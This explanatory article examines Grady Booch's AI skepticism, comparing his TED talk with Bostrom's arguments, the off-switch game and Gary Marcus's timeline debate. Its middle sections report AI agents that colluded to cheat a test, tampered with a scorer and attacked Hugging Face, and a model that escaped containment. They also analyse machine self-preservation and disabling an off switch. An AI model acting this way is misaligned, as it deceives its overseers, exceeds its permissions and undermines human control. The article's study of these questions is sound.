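# Criticisms of Grady Booch's AI skepticism and Booch's replies

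## Who Grady Booch is and what Booch has claimed about AI

Grady Booch (born 1955) is an American software engineer who created the Unified Modeling Language (UML) in the 1990s with Ivar Jacobson and James Rumbaugh. UML is a standard set of diagrams for showing how the parts of a program fit together and what they do when it runs. Booch is also a public skeptic about artificial intelligence, but he led AI research at IBM, expects that people will one day build an artificial mind, and writes code with the help of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. He doubts that such a mind is close and, at least in his best-known talk, that it would be dangerous. He also distrusts much of what AI companies say about their products.

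### An architect's route into AI

Booch studied at the US Air Force Academy and then managed ground support for space missions at Vandenberg Air Force Base. In the early 1980s he published papers on object-oriented design, a term he coined, according to his official biographies. In this method, a programmer divides a system into objects, each of which combines data with the operations that may act on it, so that a change inside one object affects the others as little as possible. He was chief scientist of Rational Software from its founding in 1981, joined IBM when it bought Rational in 2003, and worked in IBM's research division until December 2025. There he worked mainly on software architecture, roughly the design decisions that are hard to reverse.

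Booch came to AI as an architect. In his July 2011 column *The Soul of a New Watson*, he described IBM's question-answering system Watson as both new and exploratory. About five years later, he was leading Watson/M, IBM's research on "embodied cognition". The abstract for his February 2017 talk *What is the Self?* describes putting Watson's ability to reason and learn into a robot, an avatar, the walls of an operating room or a spacecraft, so that it can sense and act where people live and work. Booch told eWEEK in *IBM Aims Watson at Embodied Cognition* that he wanted customers who might need a robot, from hotels to factories.

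Booch also said in the talk that "embodiment is a requirement for true intelligence," as reported in Stevens Institute of Technology's *IBM Watson's Chief Scientist Shares Glimpse of the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. He intended the machines to have an identity. He admitted that engineers find it hard to work out why a learning system behaves as it does, and harder still to correct it, which he called "a pretty gnarly problem." That admission is in some tension with a TED talk that appeared online the same month, in which he trusts such systems partly because people teach them instead of programming them.

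In his TED talk, *Don't fear superintelligent AI*, Booch describes working on an engineering problem for NASA's mission to Mars. A radio signal takes 13 minutes on average to get from Earth to Mars, so mission control in Houston could not help in an emergency. The sensible solution was to build mission control into the spacecraft. Booch concluded that he needed something very much like HAL 9000, the ship's computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, but one that would not be willing to kill the crew.

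Booch has also worked on an experimental cognitive architecture of his own, which he calls Self. A cognitive architecture is a design for how the parts of a mind, such as memory, reasoning and action, fit into one working system. Self combines ideas from three researchers:

- Marvin Minsky's "society of mind" treats intelligence as the joint product of many simple agents, none of them intelligent alone.
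- Rodney Brooks's subsumption architecture runs a robot through stacked layers of behavior, each connecting sensing to action. Higher layers can override lower ones, and no central planner sits on top.
- Douglas Hofstadter's "strange loops" are patterns of self-reference, in which a system's picture of the world comes to include the system itself. Hofstadter traces the sense of being an "I" to them.

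Booch described Self in an early 2023 exchange with the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, saying only that he had "dabbled" in it. He also conceded there that he looks at AI through the lens of architecture and that this biases him.

Booch's concern with the moral side of engineering predates his Mars work. *Enjoy the beauty of what you're doing but also take responsibility!* (Danaylov, 2014) is a 50-minute interview with him on topics that included the social implications of software, whether intelligence is computable, and the technological singularity, the supposed point at which machine progress outruns human control. In it, Booch advises engineers to enjoy the beauty of their work but also to "take and own responsibility". He repeated the thought in 2023, when he told Marcus that technologists should be only one voice among many in deciding what becomes of AI. Someone could share this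 view of what builders owe the rest of society and still think that even a conscientious builder might lose control of a machine.

### Four claims

*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) means AI with flexibility, resourcefulness and reliability comparable to a human's across many domains. Marcus uses nearly the same wording, which he says was approved by Ben Goertzel and Shane Legg, two of the people who coined the term. *Superintelligence* is AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every intellectual task. An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A *large language model* (LLM) is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. ChatGPT and its successors are based on LLMs.

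Booch avoids the term AGI because he thinks it carries too much emotional and historical baggage. He prefers a spectrum that runs from intelligence, by which he means reasoning and learning, through consciousness and self-consciousness to sentience and sapience. He calls the combination of these a synthetic mind. This is more demanding than Marcus's definition, which does not require sentience, and may explain some of the difference between their forecasts.

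Booch's claim that superintelligence is nothing to fear dates from the TED talk he gave at an IBM event in November 2016. TED posted the talk in February 2017, and Complexity Digest's *Don’t fear superintelligent AI* (2017) mentioned it on the 17th. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* describes superintelligence as a possible existential threat. In the talk, Booch says Bostrom is "fundamentally wrong" because people will pass their values on to these machines and can always unplug them. The talk had about 2.9 million views by early 2020.

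Booch's second claim, which he made on Twitter in early 2023, is that AGI will not come in our lifetimes. When Marcus challenged him, Booch said AGI was "a few generations" away. Marcus thought it quite possible before 2100.

Booch has said for years that LLMs are unreliable. He called them "inherently wonky" in the exchange with Marcus. According to the notes to a February 2026 podcast, Oxide and Friends' *Software Engineering Past, Present, and Future with Grady Booch*, he called them unreliable narrators that cannot do abductive reasoning, which means working back from evidence to its likeliest explanation. The hosts say they made the list of topics with "some LLM assistance", so the wording may not be exact, but SQLServerCentral's *Unreliable Narrators* reports the same phrase from an interview. It also reports that Booch thinks people can build more intelligent systems, but not on the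 architecture of LLMs.

Booch's most recent claim is that AI will not end software engineering. He made it in *The third golden age of software engineering*, a podcast interview released by The Pragmatic Engineer in February 2026. He was responding to a forecast by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that software engineering would be automatable within 12 months. Booch compares AI coding tools to compilers, which freed engineers from writing machine instructions by hand. He expects the tools to change the work and eliminate some jobs, but he does not expect them to take over what he regards as engineering proper, which is weighing technical, economic and ethical demands. The Pragmatic Engineer still introduced him as IBM's chief scientist for software engineering, two months after he had left.

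### Three kinds of skepticism

Booch has expressed doubts about when AGI will arrive, whether it would be dangerous, and what companies say about their products. The first is a forecast, the second concerns how such a system would behave and whether people could stop it, and the third is a judgment of the companies. Holding one of these doubts doesn't commit him to the others.

The AI researcher Oren Etzioni once argued that AI was no threat to humanity because most experts in a survey put superintelligence more than 25 years away. MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* replied that by the same reasoning people should ignore climate change, and that pointing to a long-term risk does not mean claiming it is imminent. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021), a survey of skeptics' arguments, adds that safety methods might take even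 longer to develop than the AI itself. Neither reply addresses Booch, but both seem right, so he could be correct about "a few generations" without that supporting his TED talk. Booch appears to see the distinction himself, since he told Marcus that he would be frightened at how humanity would cope if a synthetic intelligence appeared within a single generation.

Booch's argument about whether to fear AI, in turn, does not depend on when AGI arrives. In the TED talk, he asks the audience to accept for a moment that engineers can build the kind of AI he wants for Mars, before asking whether anyone should fear it. Someone who expected AGI next year could accept every step of his answer. The case for danger began in the same conditional form. Newport, in *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, recalls that until ChatGPT appeared, writers such as Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky were working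 out what would happen *if* a rogue AI existed.

Booch's bluntest statement about the AI companies is a joke he posted on Bluesky in November 2025: "Any sufficiently advanced AI hype is indistinguishable from grift." Marcus shares this distrust and is as scornful of the claims for LLMs, but he expects AGI sooner than Booch does and says he is not at all sure how humanity would fare beside a superior intelligence. Newport's *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm* dismisses superintelligence but calls for intervention against the AI labs, on the grounds that their pursuit of it leads them into reckless experiments. Booch distrusts the companies but uses their tools, and in the interview where he called Amodei's forecast "utter bullshit" he also called Claude his "go to system".

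Booch's case against Amodei rested partly on motive, because Amodei leads a company that needs to make money. Yampolskiy makes a similar argument about the skeptics, saying that people whose careers and funding depend on AI have a reason to play down its dangers. That argument would fit Booch reasonably well, since he was running an IBM research program on AI when he told an audience at an IBM event not to fear the technology. No published critic appears to have put this to him. On its own, the argument would be weak against either side, because a person with an interest in a forecast can still be right.

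Booch believes AGI is possible. "The mind is computable," he told Marcus, and he therefore expects a synthetic mind someday. In Bluesky posts from 2025, he described sentience as a consequence of the laws of physics, though a rare one that took evolution millions of years. He thus differs from skeptics who hold that a machine could never match a human mind, and critics who argue that one could are defending a claim he already accepts. His disagreement is about how much work remains. In his view, researchers are making good progress on the separate parts of a mind but do not yet know how to assemble them.

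### How much of the criticism names Booch

Few critics have replied to Booch directly, which is surprising given that his talk has millions of views. Other skeptics have received direct replies. A list kept by Luke Muehlhauser includes responses to the psychologist Steven Pinker, the philosopher John Searle and Rodney Brooks, the roboticist whose ideas went into Self. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) lists Olle Häggström's article "Johan Norberg is dead wrong about AI risk" in its bibliography. Academic works do cite Booch's talk, but without necessarily rebutting it. Grace's *List of sources arguing against existential risk from AI* (2022) omits the talk, although that page is short and is labeled incomplete. The talk may have drawn few replies partly because it is short. It lasts about ten minutes, and Booch tells the audience that he has no time to unpack all of Bostrom's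 argument.

Most of the criticism that bears on Booch's claims is therefore about AI skepticism in general. Yampolskiy sorts skeptics' objections into six groups, and several entries could summarize Booch's views: "Too Far", "No Obvious Path to Get to AGI from Current AI", and "We can Always just Turn it Off". Yampolskiy also complains that people with the wrong expertise dominate the debate. He says a software developer is not necessarily an expert in security, just as someone who knows all about cement may know nothing about where to put the emergency exits. A critic could say this of Booch, but it would not address his reasons, and his years of work on learning machines make the complaint fit him less well than the "web-developers" Yampolskiy has in mind.

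Two published pieces discuss Booch by name as a skeptic. The shorter, Philosophy Talk's *Should You Fear AI?*, was online by September 2017, when a reader commented on it. It summarizes his TED talk in a paragraph, asks whether Booch is "too optimistic about the innocence of superintelligent AI", and invites readers to answer.

The other is the long, friendly exchange with Marcus, who says he and Booch rarely disagree. Both approved the transcript, so it is good evidence of what Booch thought in early 2023. The exchange is almost entirely about timing. When they reached the question of whether AGI might bring about the fall of civilization, Marcus said they were not there to debate that, "not today, anyway".

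## Whether people could control a superintelligent AI: objections to the TED talk

Booch's case against fearing superintelligent AI takes up about half of his TED talk. He makes it quickly, with jokes, and it comes down to six premises:

1. People teach such systems instead of programming them, and in doing so pass on their own values.
2. Training one takes far more than an individual's resources, and people would see it coming.
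3. "Super knowing" is different from "super doing". A superintelligence could threaten all of humanity only if it had dominion over the whole world, and nobody is building that.
4. It would have to compete with human economies for resources.
5. People can always unplug it.
6. Worrying about superintelligence now distracts people from problems that computing already causes.

Booch's conclusion can hold even if one of his premises is false. If people can always unplug a machine, what it has learned matters much less, and if it has learned to care about people, they may never need to unplug it. An objector has to show that both protections could fail in the same system.

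Eliane Mitchell's Philosophy Talk post appears to be the only published criticism that names the talk. In it, Mitchell questions Booch's optimism but doesn't say which step of his argument is wrong. One reader commented that he worried about people's will to restrain technology, not about technology itself. Mitchell replied by citing the Partnership on AI, a coalition that IBM and other companies had formed to improve the industry's practices. Booch did not join the discussion, and no reply by him has turned up elsewhere. The other objections below were not responses to Booch, and some were published before his talk.

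### What Bostrom argued

Booch summarizes Bostrom's "basic argument" as saying that superintelligent systems will have such an "insatiable thirst for information" that they will perhaps learn how to learn, and eventually discover that they may have goals contrary to human needs.

Bostrom argues for his conclusion differently, using two theses that he defended in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) and repeated in *Superintelligence*, the book Booch mentions. The *orthogonality thesis* holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, meaning something an agent pursues for its own sake. By intelligence, Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A machine could be very skilled at all three and have only one final goal, to count the grains of sand on one island.

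The *instrumental convergence thesis* holds that agents with very different final goals will still tend to pursue some of the same instrumental goals, which are things that help with almost any aim. Bostrom discusses five:

- staying in existence
- keeping its present final goals
- becoming more intelligent
- getting better technology
- acquiring resources

Suppose a machine's only goal is to calculate digits of pi. It will calculate more of them if it keeps running and has more computers. People might switch it off, and they use energy and materials that could go into computing, so with enough power, it would have a reason to remove them even if it didn't dislike them.

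Booch's summary of Bostrom's argument gets the conclusion roughly right but the reasoning wrong. Bostrom expects an agent to seek other things besides information, and he says it may have little use for information if, for instance, it can rely on expert advice. He mentions the sea squirt, which digests part of its own brain once it has settled on a rock. Bostrom's machine also has its goals from the start, and a reason to protect them, rather than discovering them after a long education. Booch's version sounds more like several of the films he has just listed, in which a machine wakes up and turns on its makers.

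Booch's most serious omission is self-preservation. A summary of *Superintelligence* published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies lists self-preservation and goal protection as the book's first two instrumental goals. Booch leaves both out and then tells the audience that people can always unplug the machine. He didn't have time to unpack the whole argument, which partly excuses him, but an accurate summary would have been no longer than his. His summary is therefore unfair, though probably because of haste.

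Booch could accept the orthogonality thesis, which is about which minds are possible, and still disagree with Bostrom. As *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014) points out, Bostrom supposes only that a superintelligence *could be* programmed with stable, overwhelming final goals. Bostrom says that if designers can reliably give a machine the goals they want, people can predict that it will pursue them. But he thinks it would probably be easier to build a machine that cares only about pi than one that cares about human welfare. Their real disagreement is over whether teaching is enough to give a machine the goals its designers want, as Booch thinks it is.

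### Teaching by example

Booch gives three examples of teaching. He would show a system thousands of flowers of the kinds he likes, and have it play thousands of games of Go while teaching it to tell good games from bad ones. He would train a legal assistant on a body of law, "fusing" with it the sense of mercy and justice that the law contains. He calls this material *ground truth*, the examples and labels that a system's trainers treat as correct.

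A system trained on the flowers will get good at picking out flowers that Booch would like, but that doesn't mean it likes flowers. The legal assistant is a harder case, because court decisions record people being merciful, and a system trained on them could learn a lot about when mercy is appropriate. But it would give the same answers during training whether it aimed to be merciful, to predict what a judge would say, or to get high marks from whoever grades it. These goals would lead to different behavior only in a new situation, such as one where it could get a high mark by fooling the grader. Good behavior on the examples is therefore weak evidence of which goal the system has. Bostrom describes an extreme case, in which a machine cooperates with people only while doing so serves its goal, then turns on them.

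Booch's wording is more cautious than his conclusion. He says an AI will "eventually embody some of our values", without saying which values or how soon. Earlier in the talk, he says engineers can build a system that sets goals and carries out plans. But when he asks whether they can build one with an ethical and moral foundation, he answers, "This we must learn how to do", which implies that they cannot do it yet.

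The clearest recent test of what training instills came in July 2026, when AI agents at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarizes an inquiry by the research groups METR and Redwood Research. The agents were taking a hacking test and were supposed to work separately, but about 1,200 of them used an unauthorized message board to help each other cheat, and about 700 joined the attack. The most common motive investigators found in the agents' written reasoning was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could trick it or tamper with it.

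This looks much like a system that has learned to get high marks. Some agents also joined to obtain login credentials or shared infrastructure, a small-scale form of resource acquisition. The cause is less certain. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants companies to find out what motives drive such incidents and how they arise from training and deployment.

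Some of the evidence favors Booch. Greenblatt reports that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, and commenters discussing the full report on the web forum LessWrong highlighted an agent that judged the attack malicious and refused to take part. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) found that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to finish them or appear to. But METR knew of no case, outside artificial scenarios, of an agent doing something egregious to gain long-term power. The break-in happened after that report but doesn't clearly contradict it, since the agents were mostly trying to do well on a test. Training seems to have given these systems some human values, but not dependably enough to justify Booch's remark that he would trust such an AI as much as a well-trained human, "if not more".

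### Who could build it and what it could do

In the talk, Booch asks about "some well-funded nongovernment organization", but his answer is about a lone wolf. He is probably right that nobody could train a very capable AI alone, but a well-funded organization could afford the training. The LessWrong comment *Bostrom should modify his standard reply* adds that even a perfect way of containing an AI would not be enough, because someone malicious could release a dangerous system on purpose and someone careless might not bother to contain theirs.

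People can also know that a system is coming without knowing what it will do. OpenAI had hardly hidden that it was building capable agents. Yet according to an OpenAI presentation that Greenblatt cites, agents had been using unauthorized message boards in training since May. The attack still happened in July. That same month, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described new kinds of failure in a model trained for long tasks. The company's tests had missed these failures, and it found them only when its own staff began using the model.

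Booch's distinction between knowing and doing is sound, since a system that can only answer questions has no direct way to hurt anyone. However, his Mars project shows why engineers would let a system do more than that. Booch says HAL threatened the crew only insofar as it commanded all aspects of the ship. But the onboard mission control he wants to build would be of little use in an emergency if it could not act on its own, and the crew would depend on the ship for everything. Their protection would come from Booch's plan to leave out the "homicidal tendencies". So in the one system he describes in detail, safety depends on the machine's values and hardly at all on limits to its power.

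Booch's claim is about a threat to all of humanity. Control of a spacecraft falls short of that, and the July agents, which acted on another company's computers, came nowhere near it either. But Bostrom argues that even if a superintelligence did not start out with dominion over the world, it would have a reason to gain power and would be good at finding ways to do so. Booch replies that nobody is building AIs that direct the tides or command "capricious, chaotic humans", which is true but only covers the powers people intend to give AIs.

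The premise about economic competition may support Booch's critics. If a superintelligence had to compete with people for resources, its interests would conflict with theirs, and it would matter a great deal which side competed better. Booch seems to assume that human economies would compete successfully. Bostrom gives him some support, saying that agents facing rivals of similar power may not find it worthwhile to seek more, and that nobody fully understands how such rivalry would change their incentives. Bostrom's argument is clearest for a superintelligence with no serious rivals. Booch's point would have some merit if many systems of similar strength existed or if people kept control of enough of the economy, but he doesn't explain why either would be true.

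### The off switch

In his own earlier TED talk, which the LessWrong comment quotes, Bostrom had already answered the idea that people could simply switch a machine off. He asked where the off switch to the internet is, and why chimpanzees never flicked the off switch to humanity. He answered that people can anticipate threats and plan around them, and that a superintelligence would be better at this. Booch does not mention this reply. HAL is not an encouraging example either, because in the film an astronaut disconnects it only after it has killed the rest of the crew.

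*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models the question mathematically. The paper dates from the same month as Booch's talk and does not mention him. It describes a robot that wants to do what is best for a human but is unsure what that is. The robot can carry out its plan immediately without consulting the human, switch itself off, or propose the plan and wait while the human decides whether to press the off switch.

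Suppose the robot assigns a 60% chance to the plan being worth +10 to the human and a 40% chance to it being worth −20. A rational human knows which it is and presses the switch only if the plan is bad.

| Robot's choice | If the plan is good | If the plan is bad | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −20 | −2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for the human | +10 | 0 | +6 |

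If the robot acts at once, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2. If it waits, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6, because the human stops the plan exactly when it would do harm. The robot's own goal therefore gives it a reason to leave its off switch alone.

In general, if *U* is the plan's value to the human and π(*U*) is the probability that the human lets it go ahead, the robot's incentive to wait is

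Δ = E[π(*U*) × *U*] − max(E[*U*], 0),

where E means the expected value. The first term is what the robot expects from waiting, and the second is the better of acting at once and switching off. In the example, Δ is 6 − 0 = 6. The human need not be perfect. If she made the wrong decision with probability *e* whether the plan was good or bad, waiting would be worth 6 − 14*e*, and the robot should still wait unless she was wrong more than about 43% of the time.

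Now suppose the robot is certain that the plan is worth +10. Acting at once and waiting for a rational human are both worth 10, so the robot gains nothing by waiting. If the human has a 10% chance of pressing the switch by mistake, waiting is worth only 9, and the robot does better by disabling the switch. But the robot may be certain and wrong. If the plan is really worth −20, the human may be pressing the switch for that reason, but the robot will attribute it to human error.

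A robot should sometimes ignore its off switch, as in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the child turn it off. They also show that designers cannot make a machine as uncertain as possible about what people want, because it would then be useless. Their model assumes that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about what she wants. If it had other sources, the robot might disable the switch, learn what it needed from them, and only then decide whether to go ahead.

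Their simplest results also depend on particular assumptions about the robot's beliefs and the human's mistakes. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls these assumptions typically unrealistic and works out what the robot would do for any beliefs and any pattern of human error.

The assumption that the human knows whether the plan is good may be the most doubtful one for a superintelligence. If she knew no more than the robot in the example, she would press the switch every time, since the plan is worth −2 on average, and waiting would be worth nothing to the robot. The whole gain of 6 comes from what she knows and the robot does not. Even if people always know more than a machine about what they want, they could easily know less about what its plans would do.

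The game makes Booch's "always" look too strong. Whether people can unplug a machine depends partly on whether it has a reason to stop them, which designers can partly control. The game also suggests that two of his reassurances can work against each other. The more certain a machine is of the values people have taught it, the less reason it has to let them correct it, which is fine only if they taught it well.

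### Switching off real systems

In September 2026 an OpenAI research model that was supposed to be training offline got past the company's restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the model ran for another two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand. OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and most tool use for its most capable models. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reported that the company admitted it had assumed in its safety case that the model could not reach the live internet. Training resumed on October 1, after 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked*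 (2026).

OpenAI now has a better switch. Its *Control Room* describes a central system that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and that also stops the output if the system itself goes down. This system is one of several layers of protection. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, also covers isolating models during research and monitoring them closely once staff begin to use them.

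These events support Booch's premise. People unplugged the machine, and the company then stopped much of its most advanced work for over a week. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that the company had already paused some training for two weeks after the July break-in. Nothing in TechSpot's account indicates that the model itself caused the shutdown to fail.

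But a switch is useful only if someone knows to press it and the machinery works, which it did not in September. In July the agents' activity went on for days, and by OpenAI's own account the compromise of its infrastructure continued after July 13, the last day of the period that the outside investigators mainly studied. The investigators' agreement with OpenAI excluded the question of how well its safeguards had worked. OpenAI's new system covers only its own research computers, so it could not stop a copy running somewhere else, and Bostrom notes that software agents can easily copy themselves exactly. None of these models was a superintelligence planning to avoid shutdown, so stopping them is weak evidence about whether people could stop one that was.

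### Whether the worry is a distraction

Near the end of the talk, Booch calls worrying about superintelligence now "in many ways a dangerous distraction". He would rather people think about how to organize society when it needs less human labor, spread education while respecting differences, and improve healthcare. Newport made a related complaint in September 2026, after several Anthropic employees said publicly that the kinds of AI they were building could kill billions of people within a few years. He answered that nobody knows how to build a superintelligence or whether it is even possible.

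Booch offers no evidence that concern about superintelligence takes attention away from jobs or schools. Some safety work addresses both superintelligence and more immediate risks. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before any company continues a frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. This documentation would help prevent another break-in like July's, whether or not anyone builds a superintelligence.

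The charge of distraction depends more on timing than any other part of the talk. It is more plausible if superintelligence is generations away than if it might arrive in ten years, and Booch admitted to Marcus that a sudden arrival would frighten him too.

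## Whether AGI is generations away: objections to Booch's timeline

In early 2023, Booch tweeted that AGI would not come in our lifetimes. Marcus found this too pessimistic, wrote that his own skepticism "has limits", and invited Booch to discuss it on the record. In Marcus's transcript, Booch restates the forecast more loosely, as "AGI will not happen anytime soon".

Booch and Marcus agreed about LLMs, and Marcus writes that they mostly agree on what is missing, including reasoning, common sense and theory of mind (the ability to work out what others believe and want). But Marcus thought the field would probably abandon its mistaken approach in time to reach AGI this century.

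Booch's and Marcus's forecasts are closer than they sound, and the two differ more in their reasons than in their dates. Booch describes Marcus as expecting AGI "within a few decades", but Marcus defends a figure of 75 years. Booch's "few generations" also come to 75 years if he means three generations of 25 years each. If AGI arrived in 2080, both would have been right.

### Booch's reasons

Booch calls himself a historian of computing who is "conditioned to be a contrarian" about predictions like this one. Norbert Wiener hoped to build artificial intelligence from analog mechanisms, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell from formal logic, and Edward Feigenbaum from "knowledge engineering", which meant writing down experts' rules. Booch thinks people who now expect AGI from more data and chips are repeating their mistake.

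This record is a good reason to distrust anyone who names a year, but a weaker reason to believe that AGI is "a few generations" away, because someone who always predicts that the next attempt will fail will be right until one succeeds. One of the old failures also counts against Booch. In his February 2026 interview with The Pragmatic Engineer, he said researchers had written off early neural networks partly because they lacked the computing power to run them. More hardware was therefore part of the answer then, although he told Marcus that what remains is not a hardware problem.

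Booch also points out that evolution took about 300 million years to get from the first neurons to us, and he doubts that engineers can compress the remaining work into a few decades. (Later in the conversation the figure is "several million years", so he probably didn't mean it as a measurement.) Marcus does not take this up, but the obvious objection is that evolution was not directed at building a mind, so the time it took is weak evidence of how long people need when they are trying to build one. Evolution took just as long to produce an animal that could play Go, and programmers built a machine that could play it within decades.

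Booch's third reason is that scientists have mapped the whole nervous system of "the common worm" and still have no artificial worms. He probably means the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons. The example is a good argument against the idea that a wiring diagram is enough to copy a brain, since a diagram shows which neurons connect but not everything that passes between them. But LLMs were not built from a map of a brain, and AGI need not be either. Booch used the example again in 2026, more carefully, to argue that a nervous system has an architecture that a list of its connections leaves out.

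Architecture is Booch's main reason for thinking AGI is generations away. Marcus had said that data was solved, computing power mostly solved, and the rest "mostly a matter of software". Booch answered that it is never just a matter of software, and cited self-driving cars and the tax authority's aging systems. He had studied many cognitive architectures, including Soar and ACT-R, and found that their designers always believed they had made the right decisions even though "there is so much more to do". He saw nothing in the near future of computing from which researchers could learn how to join the parts of a mind.

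Marcus agrees with much of this. He ends his argument with "architecture is all" and calls integration a "huge huge unsolved problem". He says that in his darkest moments he agrees with Booch about the date, because John McCarthy was already worrying about common sense in 1959 and still nobody had a solution Marcus could take seriously.

### Marcus's objections

Marcus's best historical example is genetics, which took just under 40 years to get from the key idea to a working technology. In 1944 Oswald Avery found that genes are made of DNA, rather than protein as people had long thought. Watson and Crick worked out DNA's structure in 1953, with the help of Rosalind Franklin's data. Others cracked the genetic code and explained the basics of gene expression by the 1960s, and in 1983 Kary Mullis developed PCR, a way of copying DNA in quantity.

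The example shows that a stalled field can move quickly once it drops a mistake. But Marcus measures that progress from Avery's discovery, and by his own account AI had not yet had an equivalent. He admits that nobody can predict when new ideas will come or how many the field needs. His case is stronger on the pace of progress after they come. The transformer, the neural network design behind modern LLMs, dates from 2017 and was widely used by 2023. Marcus expects that even a new kind of chip would take 30 years, not 100.

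Marcus also asks whether Booch means that AGI must wait for sentient AI, since Booch's spectrum runs up to sentience and sapience. Marcus sees no clear criteria for sentience and doesn't think AGI requires it. He would count the computer in *Star Trek* as AGI whether or not it feels anything.

Booch replies "I never say never" rather than yes or no, and returns to his spectrum. He then adopts Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's definition of intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. His test is whether an AI that plays video games could apply its skills to controlling a shipyard crane, navigating a New York street to shop, or cooking in a kitchen it has never seen. Neither the definition nor the test requires sentience. By the end, he and Marcus are using nearly the same standard, and Booch's longer timeline depends almost entirely on how hard it is to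 join the parts.

### How many discoveries, and how fast

Marcus asked how many key discoveries remained and how long they would take. Booch called this "the right question" and listed areas that needed work, such as planning, goals and memory, but gave no number. Marcus said that if the field needed seven discoveries and made one every ten years, he would "still win the bet".

If researchers must make *N* discoveries one after another and each takes *t* years, the total is *N* × *t*. Seven discoveries at ten years each would take 70 years, five years under the 75-year limit. At 11 years each, they would take 77 years, and Marcus would lose. Ten discoveries at ten years each would take 100 years, which would fit Booch's timeline.

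If researchers can pursue *k* lines at once and the discoveries divide evenly among them, the total time falls to *N* × *t* / *k*, so ten discoveries at a decade each take 50 years along two lines. Faster research also shortens the total, and ten discoveries would fit into 75 years if the overall pace were a third faster than one a decade.

Real discoveries don't keep to a schedule, either. Suppose they arrive at random and independently, at an average rate that gives *m* of them in 75 years. The chance of making at least *N* in that time is

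P = 1 − Σ e^(−*m*) *m*^*j* / *j*!, summed over *j* from 0 to *N* − 1.

| Discoveries needed | Chance within 75 years at one a decade | Chance at two a decade |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 62% | 99% |
| 10 | 22% | 93% |

So even by his own numbers, Marcus would lose more than a third of the time. The result is very sensitive to both inputs, and neither man gave a reason for choosing a particular value for either.

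Booch could also object that parallel work speeds up the separate discoveries but not the work of combining them. If ten discoveries took 50 years along two parallel lines of research, and combining them took another 30, the total would be 80 years. Booch did not make this calculation. It assumes that integration can't start until every part is finished, but engineers often join crude parts first and improve them afterward.

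Anthropic said in August that AI had made its research significantly faster, though it did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Even if AGI required ten discoveries, a speedup of a third, sustained for 75 years, would be enough for Marcus's timeline to hold. But a company can get much faster at improving its existing systems without finding a missing idea any sooner.

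### What had arrived by late 2026

A critic could say that progress in AI has made Booch's view out of date. Nobody appears to have put this to him in print, but his claims in the dialogue are specific enough to check. OpenAI has announced progress on old unsolved problems in mathematics and the theory of computing, in areas such as geometry and cryptography. In November it also published *Research acceleration* (2026), a study of how its coding agents perform on research work. The figures for unaided work below come from EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

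| What Booch said in early 2023 | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Reasoning would make "astonishing progress" in the next few decades. | AI has solved open problems that had resisted mathematicians for years. |
| An AI that could work out how to do an unfamiliar task, and keep trying until it got a reasonable result, would be "a momentous shift". | OpenAI's agents finished an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. |
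| Carrying skills to a crane, a city street or a strange kitchen needed "considerable work". | Results in mathematics and coding involve no robot and do not test this. |
| Nobody knew how to join the parts of a mind into a whole. | Agents now combine reasoning, planning and the use of tools, but unreliably. |

Reasoning came much sooner than Booch's wording suggests. Mathematics mostly tests deduction, so it is a weaker test of abduction, which he still considered beyond LLMs in 2026. The shift he described has at least begun on unfamiliar tasks. An agent that does several hours of research alone has to find information it wasn't given and recover from its own mistakes, although OpenAI's agents still failed more often than they succeeded.

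Booch could still fairly say that the recent gains have come in tasks that don't require a body. He told The Pragmatic Engineer that most current AI is "disembodied", with no connection to the physical world. Marcus promised that when software passed the crane and kitchen test, he or Booch would owe the other a pizza. They set no deadline, so it is unclear who would owe it.

The last row is the hardest to judge because people can read the same progress in two ways. OpenAI reports that it improved GPT-5.6's performance on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to discover, by changing two settings, without training a larger model. One setting let the model keep its earlier reasoning, and the other condensed its record of what it had already done. Booch could call these changes architecture, in which case he was right about what was missing but seems to have overestimated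 how long some of it would take. If most of the progress since 2023 has instead come from scale, he was wrong about what was missing.

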